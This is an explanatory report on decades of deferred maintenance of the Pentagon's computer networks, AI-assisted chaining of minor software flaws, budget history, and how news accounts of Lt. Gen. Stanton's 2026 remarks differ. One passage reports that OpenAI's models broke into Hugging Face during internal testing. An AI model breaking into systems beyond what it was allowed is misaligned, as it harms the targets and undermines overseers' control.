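# Deferred modernization of the Pentagon's computer networks and the threat from AI-driven attacks

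## How the Pentagon's computer networks are built and maintained

In September 2026 Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who is in charge of defending the Pentagon's computer networks, said that three decades of postponed maintenance had left them in potential peril now that artificial intelligence (AI) can find and combine small software flaws (Lawrence, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*, 2026). The Washington Post reported that the money had gone to advanced weapons instead, and i24NEWS's *30 Years of Neglect* (2026) cited cybersecurity experts who thought the delay had made the department vulnerable. These accounts do not establish which systems and funding decisions led to the problem, how far AI changes the danger, or whether the remedies are likely to work.

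### The parts of the network

The Department of Defense (the Trump administration prefers "Department of War") has thousands of computer networks, which different organizations built at different times and then joined together. Together they are officially called the Department of Defense Information Network, or DODIN, though some documents from 2026 write DoWIN. It includes the department's computers, the cables and satellite links between them, the software and the data, and some of the equipment is leased. Payroll, shops on bases, the refueling of aircraft and the operation of weapons all depend on it.

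JFHQ-DODIN's *What is the DoDIN and Why is It So Special?* (2024) gives official figures for the network's size: over 15,000 networks and cloud environments, more than 3.2 million endpoints (the devices at the edge of a network, such as laptops and printers), 4 million computers and 145,000 mobile devices. JFHQ-DODIN was then the name of the headquarters that defends the network. The figures don't fit together well, because a computer normally counts as an endpoint, so there should not be more computers than endpoints. Stanton has also given a different endpoint count, 3.5 million, according to DefenseScoop. U.S. Cyber Command's *DoD's network defense headquarters achieves full operational capability* (2018) gives an older figure for users, 3 million people on roughly 15,000 networks. All of these figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

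Most office work travels over the NIPRNet (Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network), which carries unclassified traffic such as email and supply orders and connects to the public internet through guarded gateways. The SIPRNet (Secret Internet Protocol Router Network) carries information classified up to secret, such as operational plans, and is separate from the internet. JWICS carries top-secret intelligence. A 2021 briefing by JFHQ-DODIN lists these networks alongside networks shared with allies, networks that belong to single commands or agencies, cloud services, mobile devices, and industrial control systems, the computers that run a base's power, water and similar services.

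Long-distance traffic runs over a common backbone, the Defense Information Systems Network, which uses undersea cables, fiber on land and satellite links. Each base connects its own local network to that backbone. The local network consists of switches, routers, wireless equipment and servers that the military service running the base has bought over the years.

Business systems are software for administrative work. Arrington (2025), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence Posture of Department of Defense*, listed their main uses as health, logistics, personnel and training, and told Congress that the department had retired 115 of them in fiscal 2024 and another 36 by May 2025. Retiring a system is slow, partly because other systems depend on it and partly because someone has to move its data.

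The DODIN also includes computers inside weapons. These are harder to update and maintain than office laptops because a change to an aircraft's software may first need flight safety testing, and a ship's crew has to maintain its network at sea. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, noted more than 3,000 Navy positions for network and other cyber work aboard ships.

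### Who pays, who runs, who defends

The department's components, which include the military departments and the defense agencies, control most of the money. Each component draws up its own budget, in which computing competes with its other spending. The department's chief information officer (CIO), who sets policy for computing and its security, issues guidance every year and then reviews the resulting budgets. If the review finds a weakness, Arrington explained, the CIO's office works with the component to address it in future budgets. The CIO therefore writes the security rules but does not control most of the money needed to comply with them. At a March 2026 hearing, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds said that computing budgets had long been the "bill payer"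 for other near-term needs.

The services also run most of their own networks. GAO counted 434 organizations that conduct cyberspace operations, with about 61,000 military and civilian staff and 9,500 contractors. Three quarters of the military's cyber organizations stay with their own service, where many maintain and defend its networks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Says Military Can Make Cyber Ops More Efficient*. GAO distinguishes "DODIN operations", which secure, configure, maintain and sustain the networks against threats in general before anyone attacks, from "defensive cyberspace operations", which respond to a particular intruder. The upkeep that Stanton says the military postponed is part of DODIN operations, and skipping it leaves defenders more to do later.

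The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) builds and runs the shared parts of the Pentagon's networks, including the backbone, and is taking over networks that others used to run. In late 2018 the department ordered a merger of the common computing of its "fourth estate", the headquarters and agencies outside the military departments. Costello and Johnson, of DISA's communications office, said the merger was meant to lower costs, improve support and give attackers fewer openings. The merged network, DoDNet, had taken in over 40,000 users and more than 300 sites by March 2026, according to Stanton's *Statement for the Record* (2026).

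DISA is due to move the 11 combatant commands next. These commands direct forces in a region such as Europe or for a function such as transport. Harper (2026) reported in *DISA issues additional notice to industry for massive migration of combatant commands* that they have run their own everyday computing on both the NIPRNet and the SIPRNet, for about 231,000 users at some 200 sites, and that DISA has until the end of fiscal 2028 to move them. The commands have nearly six times as many users as DISA had moved by March.

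Cyber Defense Command (DCDC) is responsible for defending the DODIN as a whole. It was called JFHQ-DODIN until May 2025, when it was renamed and given a higher standing under U.S. Cyber Command. DCDC can issue orders about network operations and security across the DODIN, but it does not own most of the devices those orders concern. A U.S. Cyber Command order of September 2024 therefore made the devices' owners responsible for defending them, according to Federal News Network's *Cyber Command’s order creates ‘inflection point’ for DoDIN*. The DODIN now has 45 areas of operation, each under a commander or director who answers for its condition.

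Stanton both directs DISA and commands Cyber Defense Command. He argues that this keeps DISA, which builds the network, coordinated with the command, which defends it, so that the command knows about changes before it has to protect them. The arrangement also means that one officer judges the defenses of networks his own agency built.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's CIO since early 2026, oversees DISA, and each military department has its own CIO. Davies wants her office to do more than write policy, according to *Seizing the digital advantage at DOD* (Graham, 2026). She told senators in March that the components varied in skill and pace. Senator Jacky Rosen saw benefits in separate CIOs, who can fit technology to their own organizations' needs.

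On an Army base, the Army pays for a router and its soldiers or contractors maintain it. DISA carries the traffic once it leaves the base, Cyber Defense Command can order a repair, and the CIO sets the standards a secure router must meet.

### The life of a router

Suppose the base buys such a router this year. The price covers the hardware and usually a contract for software updates from the maker for a set period. Before the router can carry traffic, an official must grant an authority to operate, the formal approval to run a system on a department network. Staff record the equipment's configuration, test it against the security rules and list the remaining risks, and the official decides whether to accept them. Davies described the department's process to the senators as a static snapshot. It records the system's state on the day of the test, but the router will stay in service for years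 afterward.

Some months later a researcher finds a fault in the router's software. The fault is a vulnerability if it lets someone make the router do something its owner forbids. The maker then issues a patch, a software change that repairs the fault.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch when someone other than the maker finds it or first uses it. Thieves might discover that a ballpoint pen opens a popular bicycle lock, and until the lockmaker designs a fix, careful owners are as exposed as careless ones. Good maintenance cannot close a zero-day before a patch exists, but it does determine how long the vulnerability stays open after the patch arrives.

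To install a patch on a military network, someone has to check that the router's settings will survive, arrange a time when the link can go down, and keep a way to restore the old software if the new version fails. Stanton gives the example of an infantryman in a firefight whose radio depends on the circuit and who could be cut off by a badly judged change. There are good reasons to wait a few days, but waiting months is riskier. An unpatched router is often in more danger after a patch is released than before, because attackers can compare the old software with the new and work out what the patch repaired.

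Eventually the router reaches end of support, the date when its maker stops issuing security fixes. The date is easy to ignore because the router carries traffic just as well the next morning. But people keep finding flaws in its software, and each new flaw stays unpatched for as long as the router is in use.

By then the router has become a legacy system, an old system still in use, often with hardware or software that is costly to maintain or no longer supported by its maker. Many workplaces have one. A dentist's X-ray machine, for example, may work only with a Windows 7 computer, although Microsoft ended general support for Windows 7 in 2020. The dentist keeps the old computer because replacing it means replacing the X-ray machine too. The military likewise keeps old equipment when an application that people need runs only on it.

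A technology refresh, the scheduled replacement of equipment at the end of its service life, should happen before support ends. If a base puts off replacing a router for a year to pay for something more urgent, it saves money and doesn't see the harm. It then faces the same choice the next year. Meanwhile, spare parts get scarcer, and the technician who understood the configuration moves on. Newer equipment may have to run in an outdated mode to communicate with the old router, which makes neighboring machines less secure too. When the base finally replaces the router, staff have to cross several generations of technology at once. Even then, slow approval can delay installation of the safer router while the old one keeps running.

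Technical debt is the accumulated cost of upgrades and repairs that an organization has put off. A homeowner who leaves a cracked roof tile saves the price of a tile this year but pays for rotten beams later. As with borrowing, some technical debt is worth taking on, and a commander short of ammunition may be right to delay replacing a router. But a borrower knows the balance of a loan, while few organizations can estimate what their skipped maintenance will cost, and the cost of a break-in depends on an attacker's choices as well as their own.

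DISA's move of the combatant commands gives an idea of how much catching up is needed. In August 2026, Harper reported, the agency asked companies for examples of projects in which they had surveyed a network they did not manage, planned its migration and carried it out. It was particularly interested in projects that moved users to a new standard setup while replacing the hardware. Routine maintenance spreads these jobs over many years, but they are now due within about two.

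### Why age alone is a poor guide

For security, a computer system's age matters mainly as a hint about whether it is still supported. Some banks run programs written decades ago on mainframes that the manufacturer still patches, with staff who know exactly what the machines do. People have also had longer to find and fix the faults in old software. A three-year-old security camera from a bankrupt company can be a greater risk, because no one is left to fix it.

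A system is still supported if somebody looks for flaws in it, writes patches and installs them. This can continue after the maker's published end-of-support date, since a large customer can sometimes pay for extended fixes or employ its own programmers.

None of that helps with equipment that is not on any list. A commander who doesn't know a server exists cannot patch it and will not notice when its support runs out. Davies told the senators that cloud contracts were "everywhere" in the department, and that a new central contract would let Stanton's staff see where all the cloud computing was. DISA's request to industry put "discovery", finding out which networks and devices are there, before moving anything. GAO found that the department had no ready way to identify the organizations that conduct or support cyberspace operations, so the auditors sent questions to 134 of them and identified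 another 360 in the process. This does not show whether the department's lists of devices are complete, but an organization missing from its records is unlikely to have a complete inventory.

An attacker can do more damage through an unsupported computer if it is connected to a network. To attack one in a locked room with no network connection, an intruder has to get into the room, and the damage is mostly limited to that computer. If the computer is on the NIPRNet, anyone who has broken in elsewhere on that network could use it to reach other machines. JFHQ-DODIN's rule is that a risk to one part of the DODIN counts as a risk to all of it.

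The department's main answer is zero trust, a security design that checks every user, device and request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) reports an example Stanton gave in November 2026. An Army corps commander in battle may decide to accept data of doubtful origin into the corps's own part of the network. Any of that data must cross a security checkpoint before it passes into the wider SIPRNet, so the commander can take the risk only with his own systems. Zero trust can also isolate an old machine that the department cannot yet replace, provided people know where the machine is and what it needs to connect to.

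The variety of equipment makes the networks harder to maintain and defend, because each router model has its own patches, end-of-support date and ways of failing, and a defender has to know them all. Stanton proposes a standard design across the department. He regards it as a condition for letting software make changes automatically, since no one can foresee what an automatic change will do on thousands of different networks. But a standard design also means that a flaw in the shared equipment would be present at every base. Rosen pointed out at the March hearing that a piece of bad code can copy itself across a system before anyone catches the error.

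## What officials, experts and users say about deferred upkeep

### Stanton's speech

Stanton made the remarks about postponed maintenance on 10 September 2026, the last day of a Washington conference for government officials and the companies that work with them. The organizers expected more than 3,000 people and chose "Reducing Risk in an Age of AI-Enabled Threats" as the theme (Billington CyberSecurity Summit, 2026).

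In a speech that Lawrence covered for DefenseScoop, Stanton compared the network to a tank, an aircraft and a ship. Stanton said the military understands readiness for all three, but "for some reason" had not treated its network and data as a weapon system for three decades, and had "postponed and deferred the sustainment and maintenance of our systems". A tank with a broken engine counts against its unit's readiness until mechanics fix it, while a server with an overdue patch keeps working, so nobody outside the computer room has to be told about it. Stanton wants the military to treat servers like tanks, and said that operators could no longer put off patches or operating system upgrades.

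Three weeks earlier, at a conference in Augusta, Georgia, Stanton had criticized the military's reliance on "plans of action and milestones" to postpone repairs (Jamison, 2026, *Paul Stanton Calls for Standardized Joint Force Networks*). In such a plan, the people responsible for a system list a weakness they have not repaired and set a date for repairing it. The system can stay in use until then, and if they miss the date, they can set a later one. Stanton would rather call these weaknesses deferred maintenance and make commanders answer for the risk of leaving them unpatched.

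At Billington he said that defenders used to concentrate on critical vulnerabilities, but postponement is now more dangerous because an attacker with AI can chain together flaws that look insignificant. Suppose one flaw in a base's website reveals the names of its user accounts, another lets any user read a settings file containing a password, and a third lets anyone with that password replace the server's software. A reviewer who looks at each flaw separately may rate all three as minor, even though an attacker who uses them in the right order can take control of the server.

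An organization with more flaws than its staff can fix usually starts with the worst ones, which is sensible as long as chaining minor flaws together is difficult and rare. If AI makes chaining easy, leaving the minor flaws unfixed is no longer safe. A network with thirty years of postponed repairs presumably has many of them.

Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told the Washington Post that only elite hackers used to be able to combine small flaws into a major break-in. With AI tools, he said, "You don't need to be a math genius." His comments appear in Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026), which summarizes the Post's article. If Leiserson is right that more people can attack flaws, and Stanton is right that more flaws are worth attacking, the danger grows faster than either of them suggests.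 But neither Lawrence nor Raw Story reported an example of such an attack on a Pentagon network.

Stanton did not offer AI as a substitute for upkeep. He told the Billington audience that he would not let an AI agent loose on his network unless its operators understood what it was doing, and suggested testing changes on a digital twin, a software copy of the network. Such testing is hard when the network contains "bespoke, unique solutions that you can't see", as he had put it in Augusta (AFCEA, *DISA's Stanton*, 2026). The neglected network is therefore harder to defend with AI as well as easier to attack with it.

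In November Stanton called AI an "accelerant poured onto everything for which we are responsible", Harper reported. He had been struck by an incident in which OpenAI's models, during internal testing, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But he thought the Pentagon did not need separate defenses against AI models that go astray on their own, because the defenses that keep out deliberate attackers would also stop them. On this view, AI mainly adds urgency to work the military should have been doing anyway.

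### The Washington Post's account and its retellings

The Post published its article on 17 September, a week after the speech. Other news organizations summarized it the same day. Their summaries disagree about what Stanton said, so they are a poor guide to the Post's exact wording. They include *Yapay zekanın ilerlemesiyle Pentagon'un eskiyen dijital altyapısının ulusal güvenlik riski oluşturduğu iddiası*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, and *На Западе заявили, что Пентагон годами откладывал обновление компьютерных сетей*, which Мамаев (2026) wrote for the Russian state broadcaster's news site.

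| Account | What happened over three decades | The tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, on the speech itself | The military "postponed and deferred" sustainment and maintenance | Zero-days in general have multiplied by ten |
| Raw Story | Systems went without major upgrades for nearly 30 years | AI has caused a rise in vulnerabilities across the Pentagon's networks |
| i24NEWS | The Pentagon postponed upgrading its networks for almost 30 years | A Pentagon agency has predicted it |
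| Anadolu Ajansı | The military postponed upkeep (no period given) | It has already happened, in cybersecurity vulnerabilities |
| Мамаев | The Pentagon postponed upgrades for almost 30 years, according to Stanton | The Pentagon already faces it |

Maintenance is different from upgrading. A base can replace its routers on schedule but leave the new ones unpatched for months, or keep patching twenty-year-old routers for as long as the maker issues fixes. Stanton mentioned both patches and operating-system upgrades, so the retellings had a basis for discussing upgrades. But he described a habit of putting work off, and did not say that nobody had done any major work since the 1990s.

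That stronger claim cannot be right for the DODIN as a whole, because DISA's move of users to DoDNet and the retirement of old business systems were both major work. An individual system may well have gone 30 years without a major upgrade, but none of these accounts names one. Raw Story and i24NEWS also described Stanton's command as part of the Army, which could lead readers to think he was criticizing a single service.

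The reports differ more on the tenfold increase. According to Lawrence, Stanton said that the number of zero-days had multiplied "by a factor of ten" and that defenders were "currently" facing this increase. Stanton was therefore describing the present, and i24NEWS was wrong to call it a prediction. Lawrence gives no starting date for the comparison and no source for the figure, and doesn't specify whether Stanton meant flaws that attackers had used or all flaws found before a patch existed.

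In Raw Story's version, AI has caused a tenfold spike in vulnerabilities across the Pentagon's own networks. But AI tools that search old software find flaws that were already there, perhaps for decades, so the number of known flaws can rise tenfold without any change in the software. A tenfold rise in zero-days worldwide also would not mean a tenfold rise on Pentagon networks, since many of the new ones may be in products the Pentagon does not use. Anyone can check a claim about zero-days in general against public counts of newly found flaws, but only the department could count the flaws on its own networks, and it would first need a complete list of its equipment.

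A rise in zero-days is also a weaker argument for maintenance than it seems, since upkeep cannot close a flaw before its patch exists. But it does create more maintenance work, because vendors eventually issue patches for most of the flaws they learn about. Ten times as many zero-days would mean many more patches to test and install, and a base that is already behind would fall behind faster.

### Whether the money went to weapons

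Raw Story reported that Stanton told the conference the department had chronically shortchanged network maintenance to pay for advanced weapons. i24NEWS attributed that claim to the Post instead. Lawrence's report of the speech does not include the claim, but it may not cover everything Stanton said. In the passage Lawrence quoted, Stanton used weapons as an example of good upkeep and did not say why the network had fared worse.

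Michael Horowitz, who heads defense research at the Council on Foreign Relations, supports the Post's account. According to Raw Story, he said the department had long treated network security as an afterthought and diverted money to higher-profile projects. He called modernization "a pretty urgent priority" and warned that adversaries could steal military data and disrupt American defenses. Raw Story also mentioned a GAO review that found gaps in some programs' security plans.

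Senator Rounds had made much the same point six months before the speech, at a hearing on 24 March 2026, when he called computing budgets the "bill payer" for near-term priorities. The result, he said, was "a technical debt problem of historic proportions in both hardware and software", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript. He added that adversaries were taking advantage of it, but gave no example in the open session. Rounds chairs the subcommittee on cybersecurity and has seen more of the department's accounts than most people. His statement supports the claim that computing lost money, but it doesn't show where the money went, since a near-term priority could be fuel, a pay rise or a current operation as easily as an advanced weapon.

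Two days after the Senate hearing, Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies emphasized different problems to a House subcommittee. She had promised at her confirmation hearing to "actively address tech debt", as GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Nominee Plans to Tackle Tech Debt, Boost Cybersecurity* reported. In *Transforming the Department of War’s Technology Ecosystem and Cybersecurity Program*, Davies (2026) told the subcommittee that the department also had duplicate spending to eliminate, that her office needed to "rationalize and better execute the budget and authorities" Congress had already given it, and that it concentrated too much on showing compliance with security rules.

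If duplication and paperwork cause much of the trouble, more money alone would not fix it. A base that runs two email systems pays twice for maintenance and may maintain neither well. Davies has her own interest in this explanation, since her plan would put all of the department's common computing and its cybersecurity program under her office. Her explanation and Rounds's can both be true, because an organization can have too little money for upkeep and still waste some of it.

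### Continuous modernization and deferred maintenance

Stanton testified beside Davies at the Senate hearing and sounded much more cheerful than he would in September. "We are in a perpetual state of continuous modernization," he told the senators. He said DISA had to absorb AI, commercial satellite links and mobile data centers as fast as industry produced them. His written statement did not mention postponed maintenance.

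Rounds asked both witnesses where network modernization stood, and whether troops were confident they could operate if the networks were attacked. Davies called it "active work". Stanton described extra undersea cables, more fiber on land and several kinds of satellite link, so that forces always have another route if one fails. This was a good answer about whether messages would get through, but Stanton did not tell the senators how many devices were past end of support or how long patches took to install.

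Much of what Stanton said in March is consistent with what he said in September, because he was talking about different equipment. In his written statement, he used the word "continuously" to describe the modernization of the long-distance backbone and the guarded gateways to the internet. DISA runs both, and it can install a new gateway while a military service keeps the old switches on the base behind it. When Stanton told the Billington audience that "we" had postponed maintenance, he seems to have meant the military as a whole.

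He was also talking about different work in March, when he mostly described adding new things. An organization can do that every year without maintaining the old ones, and the greater variety of equipment even makes upkeep harder. *Senate Hearing 119-163*, the record of an earlier U.S. Senate hearing, includes the claim that the department had invested billions in active defense of its network. That claim is also consistent with Stanton's speech, because the department can spend money on catching intruders without replacing the switches they come in through.

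The two accounts conflict if "continuous modernization" means that the whole network stays up to date. Stanton came closer to that meaning in the summer of 2026. Edwards (2026) reported in *Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton Outlines 4 Priorities to Strengthen DOW-Industry Collaboration* that he used the phrase to mean constant adaptation to new threats, with updates and system changes coordinated across the entire network. This fits the September speech well as a goal, but by Stanton's own account it would be false as a description of the past three decades.

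The March testimony therefore gave the public an incomplete picture. Senators may have heard more about old equipment from Stanton in the classified session that followed the 46-minute open hearing. Senator Rosen raised the "backlog of technical debt" herself, complained that the department had not been particularly timely or forthcoming in giving the committee information, and spoke of a "trust deficit".

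### What users say

People who use the department's computers complained about them well before AI became part of the argument. In January 2022 Michael Kanaan, who worked on AI for the Air Force, posted an open letter online titled "Fix Our Computers". He described waiting an hour to log on, and thought the department should get its ordinary computers working before it talked about innovation. Many other employees recognized the problem. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's CIO, replied publicly that his own staff used the same systems and understood the frustration.

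One popular letter could still reflect the problems of a single office. The Defense Business Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the department's leaders on management, later surveyed users, and about 80 percent of respondents rated their experience of the department's computing as average or worse. That doesn't mean 80 percent were unhappy, because the figure includes those who chose "average." People with complaints may also have been more likely to respond.

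Users know whether a laptop takes twenty minutes to start, but they can't see whether it has the latest patches. A computer may be slow because it is old, which suggests a missed technology refresh. It may also be slow because several security programs are scanning every file, in which case its user could be better protected than someone with a faster computer. The complaints are therefore little evidence of how easily an attacker could get in. They do support the claim that the department neglected ordinary equipment, and they come from people who were not selling anything.

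On 20 October 2026, two Marines filed a class-action lawsuit against the Pentagon over a data breach at the Defense Manpower Data Center, which keeps personnel records. They allege that the department ignored cybersecurity flaws before the breach, according to *Pentagon ignored cybersecurity flaws before data breach, Marines’ lawsuit says* (Terrill, 2026). The case is at an early stage, and this is only the plaintiffs' claim. If the case goes far enough, they may obtain internal documents about what officials knew and when, which speeches and hearings rarely provide.

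### How far to trust the witnesses

The number of news reports adds little to the evidence, because Raw Story, i24NEWS, Anadolu Ajansı and Мамаев all depend on the Post, which relied partly on the same speech that Lawrence covered. The accounts from Rounds and the users are stronger evidence because they described neglect before Stanton's speech. Lokmat Times (2026) reported that officials had similarly warned the House in March that outdated networks could hurt military readiness.

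Stanton's two posts make him unusually well placed to know the condition of the networks. He also has an interest in saying the old arrangement failed, because that supports the case for standard networks run by DISA, and the companies in the Billington audience would like to sell the equipment. Officials who admit their own organization's failures are usually more credible, but Stanton risked little by blaming three decades of neglect on "we", since his predecessors were in charge for most of that time.

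Having an interest does not make him wrong, but outsiders mostly can't check his claims. The department has good reason to keep the details classified, because a public list of unpatched military systems would help attackers. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether a witness is exaggerating the problem or playing it down. Stanton, Davies and Rounds have not publicly said how many devices are unsupported, how long patches are delayed on average or how much it would cost to catch up.

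## What budget records show about the money

The Pentagon asked for more computing money in 2025 than in 2004, even after inflation, and for about the same share of its whole budget. If it underfunded upkeep, either it divided the money poorly or its networks came to need more than the growing budget provided.

### Thirty years of totals

The department expected to spend $12.3 billion on information technology in fiscal 1998, according to Route Fifty's *DOD* (1998), and requested $26.4 billion for fiscal 2003, according to Nextgov's *DOD details IT wish list* (2002). Most of the increase seems to come from a wider definition. The 1998 figure left out most satellites, radios and command systems. It was 40 percent of what the department spent on computers, communications and command systems together, which implies a total of about $31 billion. The 2003 figure included "national security systems",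 such as telecommunications networks and the systems commanders use to direct forces. Some of the growth was real, since the 2003 request, the first after the September 11 attacks, was nearly 12 percent above the previous year's.

The evidence of a decline is better for the years just before Stanton's three decades began. GAO reported in 1995 that federal spending on information technology had risen from about $22 billion in fiscal 1991 to $26.5 billion. Civilian agencies accounted for all the growth, while the Defense Department's spending fell modestly. But the whole defense budget was shrinking after the Cold War, so the decline doesn't mean anyone had singled out computing for cuts.

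By fiscal 2004 the request had reached about $28 billion, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2003). The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025) reports a fiscal 2025 request of about $49.6 billion for ordinary computing and another $14.5 billion for "cyberspace activities", which covers cybersecurity, military operations in cyberspace and related research. The table converts the older amounts to 2025 dollars using US consumer prices.

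| Fiscal year | Billions of dollars | In 2025 dollars | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 12.3 | about 24 | General computing and some command systems |
| 2003 (request) | 26.4 | about 46 | Computing and national security systems |
| 2004 (request) | 28 | about 48 | Computing and national security systems |
| 2025 (request) | 64.1 | 64.1 | Computing and cyberspace activities |
| 2026 (request) | 15.1 | not adjusted | Cyberspace activities only |
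| 2027 (request) | 20.5 | not adjusted | Cyberspace activities only |

The 2004 and 2025 totals are the most useful to compare because both use a broad definition. The total grew by about a third after inflation. Computing made up a little over 7 percent of the department's request of about $380 billion for fiscal 2004, and about 7.5 percent of the $848 billion in regular annual funding for 2025 listed in the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). The 2025 total includes money for attacks on other countries' networks, so the share for the department's own computers may have fallen slightly. The inflation adjustment uses consumer prices, which are a rough guide to the cost of computing because hardware has become much cheaper for the speed it offers while technicians' wages have gone up.

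The department's 2027 request for cyberspace activities is about 36 percent higher than its 2026 request, a smaller increase than the 44 percent it sought for its budget as a whole. The additional money will not necessarily replace old equipment. In 2026, the $9.1 billion for cybersecurity had to cover encryption, the protection of weapons and the security of contractors as well as the department's networks. Another $5.4 billion was for offensive and defensive operations.

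The 2027 request also includes $46 billion, spread over several years, for large-scale AI computing. This is nearly as much as the department requested for all its ordinary computing in 2025. The money is part of a $350 billion package that requires Congress to pass a separate bill. If approved, it could make the computing total look much healthier without paying for any network equipment, such as switches, on Army bases. The new machines will also need upkeep.

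### Running old systems and buying new ones

Total spending can rise while spending on replacing worn-out equipment falls. In 1998 the department planned to spend $1.6 billion on buying computer equipment, about 13 percent of its $12.3 billion total, and somewhat less than $700 million on leasing it. Much of the rest went to operations, including staff and services.

For fiscal 2004, GAO divided the $28 billion into $17.4 billion for operating and maintaining existing systems and $10.5 billion for modernization. The first category, which the department called "current services", made up 62 percent of the money. It covered whatever it cost to keep a system working at its current level, including the help desk, leased lines and software licenses as well as repairs. An office could spend heavily on all of these and still use a ten-year-old network switch, so the 62 percent share does not disprove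 the complaint that the department neglected upkeep.

High running costs can result from neglect, since legacy systems often cost more to maintain. Staff may also have to retype information from an old system into a newer one, and their time adds to the cost of existing systems. According to GAO, the department reported about 2,300 business systems in 2003, all of which needed some upkeep.

The budget categories don't clearly separate replacement from modernization either. Replacing a broken switch with an equivalent one keeps the network at its current level, but installing a faster, more secure model could count as a major enhancement, which belongs under modernization. The $10.5 billion could therefore have included some overdue replacements as well as new systems. The 2004 split also can't show whether the balance shifted over the next two decades.

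The budget figures themselves were unreliable. GAO compared the department's summary of all its computing with its detailed reports on major projects. Fifteen major projects in the summary had no detailed report, and the amounts for another 73 didn't match. The differences came to about $1.6 billion. Some organizations had paid for development with research money, while others had used operating money for the same kind of work. The summary also left out the pay of some military personnel who worked on the systems.

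Congress had noticed these problems earlier. House appropriators had complained that the department funded new systems inconsistently, and had told it to correct this in the fiscal 1999 budget. The DoD Inspector General's *Information Technology Funding in the Department of Defense* followed up on those complaints. A later House report called the department's computing budget documents "too often inaccurate, misleading, and incomplete". Lawmakers would have struggled to see from them that upkeep was losing funding, even if they had been looking for it.

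### How replacement loses its place in the budget

The decision to put off replacing a network switch usually starts in a five-year plan. Each military service estimates what it will spend on people, operations, equipment and research, and the first year of the plan becomes its next budget request. If the total is too high, planners have to cut something or move it to a later year. A network project that is moved back a year still has funding in the plan, and planners can move it again the next year.

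Other spending is harder to move. The Pentagon has to pay troops, and delaying a ship can break a contract or leave a shipyard idle. A major weapon usually has its own budget line, a program manager to defend it, and factories in particular congressional districts. Network equipment is spread across hundreds of bases and accounts, so if its funding is cut, few people outside a base's communications office will notice.

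Congress then provides the money in separate appropriations, each with its own purpose and time limit. Operation and maintenance money pays for things such as repairs, electricity, fuel and civilian staff, and normally expires after one year. Research money lasts two years, and procurement money, for buying equipment, lasts three. The department has to sign contracts before the money expires but can pay the bills later.

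These rules don't suit networks well. A base can buy a few inexpensive switches with operating money, but replacing all of them at once may count as a single investment that requires procurement money. A base with only operating money can patch and repair its old switches but can't start the larger project. Any switches it does buy with operating money compete with fuel and building repairs in the same year. If fuel prices jump midyear, the base can easily save money by delaying the switches because the existing network still works.

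Stopgap budgets make this worse. When Congress hasn't passed a budget by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which funds the department at roughly the previous year's rate. The department normally can't use that money to start new programs or increase production. A base that replaced some switches last year can replace a similar number this year, but a larger program to clear the backlog has to wait. Once the full budget passes, staff may have only a few months left to spend money that expires in September.

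The military spent all of fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution, for the first time in its history, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Congress loosened the ban on new programs that year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the routine use of such resolutions reduced the military's readiness to fight. The resolutions explain some delayed network upgrades, but they delay weapons too, so those delays don't show that anyone preferred weapons to networks. However, a delayed missile program is more likely to come up at a hearing than a delayed network switch.

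The department can also be late in submitting its budget request. At the March 2026 hearing, Senator Rosen complained that the fiscal 2027 request was already nearly two months overdue, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript. The delay left the committee little time to examine the details before writing its annual defense bill.

### Ten thousand switches

Suppose a service has 10,000 network switches, each with a useful life of five years. If it bought them evenly over time, 2,000 need replacing every year, but the budget pays for only 1,200, and technicians always replace the oldest ones.

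At the end of the first year, 800 switches are overdue, or 8 percent of the network, and users probably notice nothing. The service falls another 800 behind each year, so after five years 4,000 switches are overdue. Replacing all 10,000 switches at 1,200 a year takes about 8.3 years, so the age at which technicians replace a switch rises toward 8.3 years.

The backlog stops growing in the sixth year, when the switches coming due are the 1,200 that the service bought in the first year. The service can afford to replace that many, but 40 percent of the network is still past its planned life and will remain so for as long as the budget stays the same. A budget officer who checks only whether the service is replacing switches as they come due will miss this existing backlog.

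If the service returns to buying 2,000 switches a year, the backlog shrinks by 800 a year and takes five years to clear. To clear the backlog in one year, the service would have to buy 5,200 switches: the 4,000 overdue plus the 1,200 that come due that year. That is more than four times what it had been buying, and it would have to replace all 5,200 five years later. A large one-time sum can fix the backlog, but the service will face a similar bill in the next cycle unless it spreads out its purchases and keeps paying for them.

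An outsider can't judge from a budget cut alone how much risk the department took on, because switches don't all fail or lose support after five years. If the maker issues patches for nine years, a switch replaced after 8.3 years is still supported, and the service may have saved money sensibly. If support ends after six years, the same budget leaves the service with thousands of switches that no longer get patches.

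### What the Clinger-Cohen Act required

Congress tried to improve these decisions near the start of the period Stanton described. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 required federal agencies to appoint chief information officers and set up a process for managing computing as an investment. Agencies had to compare proposed projects before choosing among them, check their costs and progress, evaluate the results, and connect this process to their budget decisions. In principle, officials would then weigh a new payroll system against new network equipment and stop failing projects.

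The department was slow to do this. GAO official Jack Brock (1999), in *Defense Information Management*, testified that it was still designing and testing its approach almost three years after the act. Its plan for computing set department-wide goals but left the components to identify the money to reach them. Brock's team checked the plans of the Army, Navy, Air Force and DISA, and none identified the money. Officials had also replaced specific measures of success in a revised draft with more general ones.

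Brock blamed the department's organization more than a shortage of money. The services had their own budgets and systems, and they resisted attempts to standardize. One group of officials had spent over $700 million on a common set of supply systems that the department later abandoned. The Clinger-Cohen Act was meant to prevent this kind of waste.

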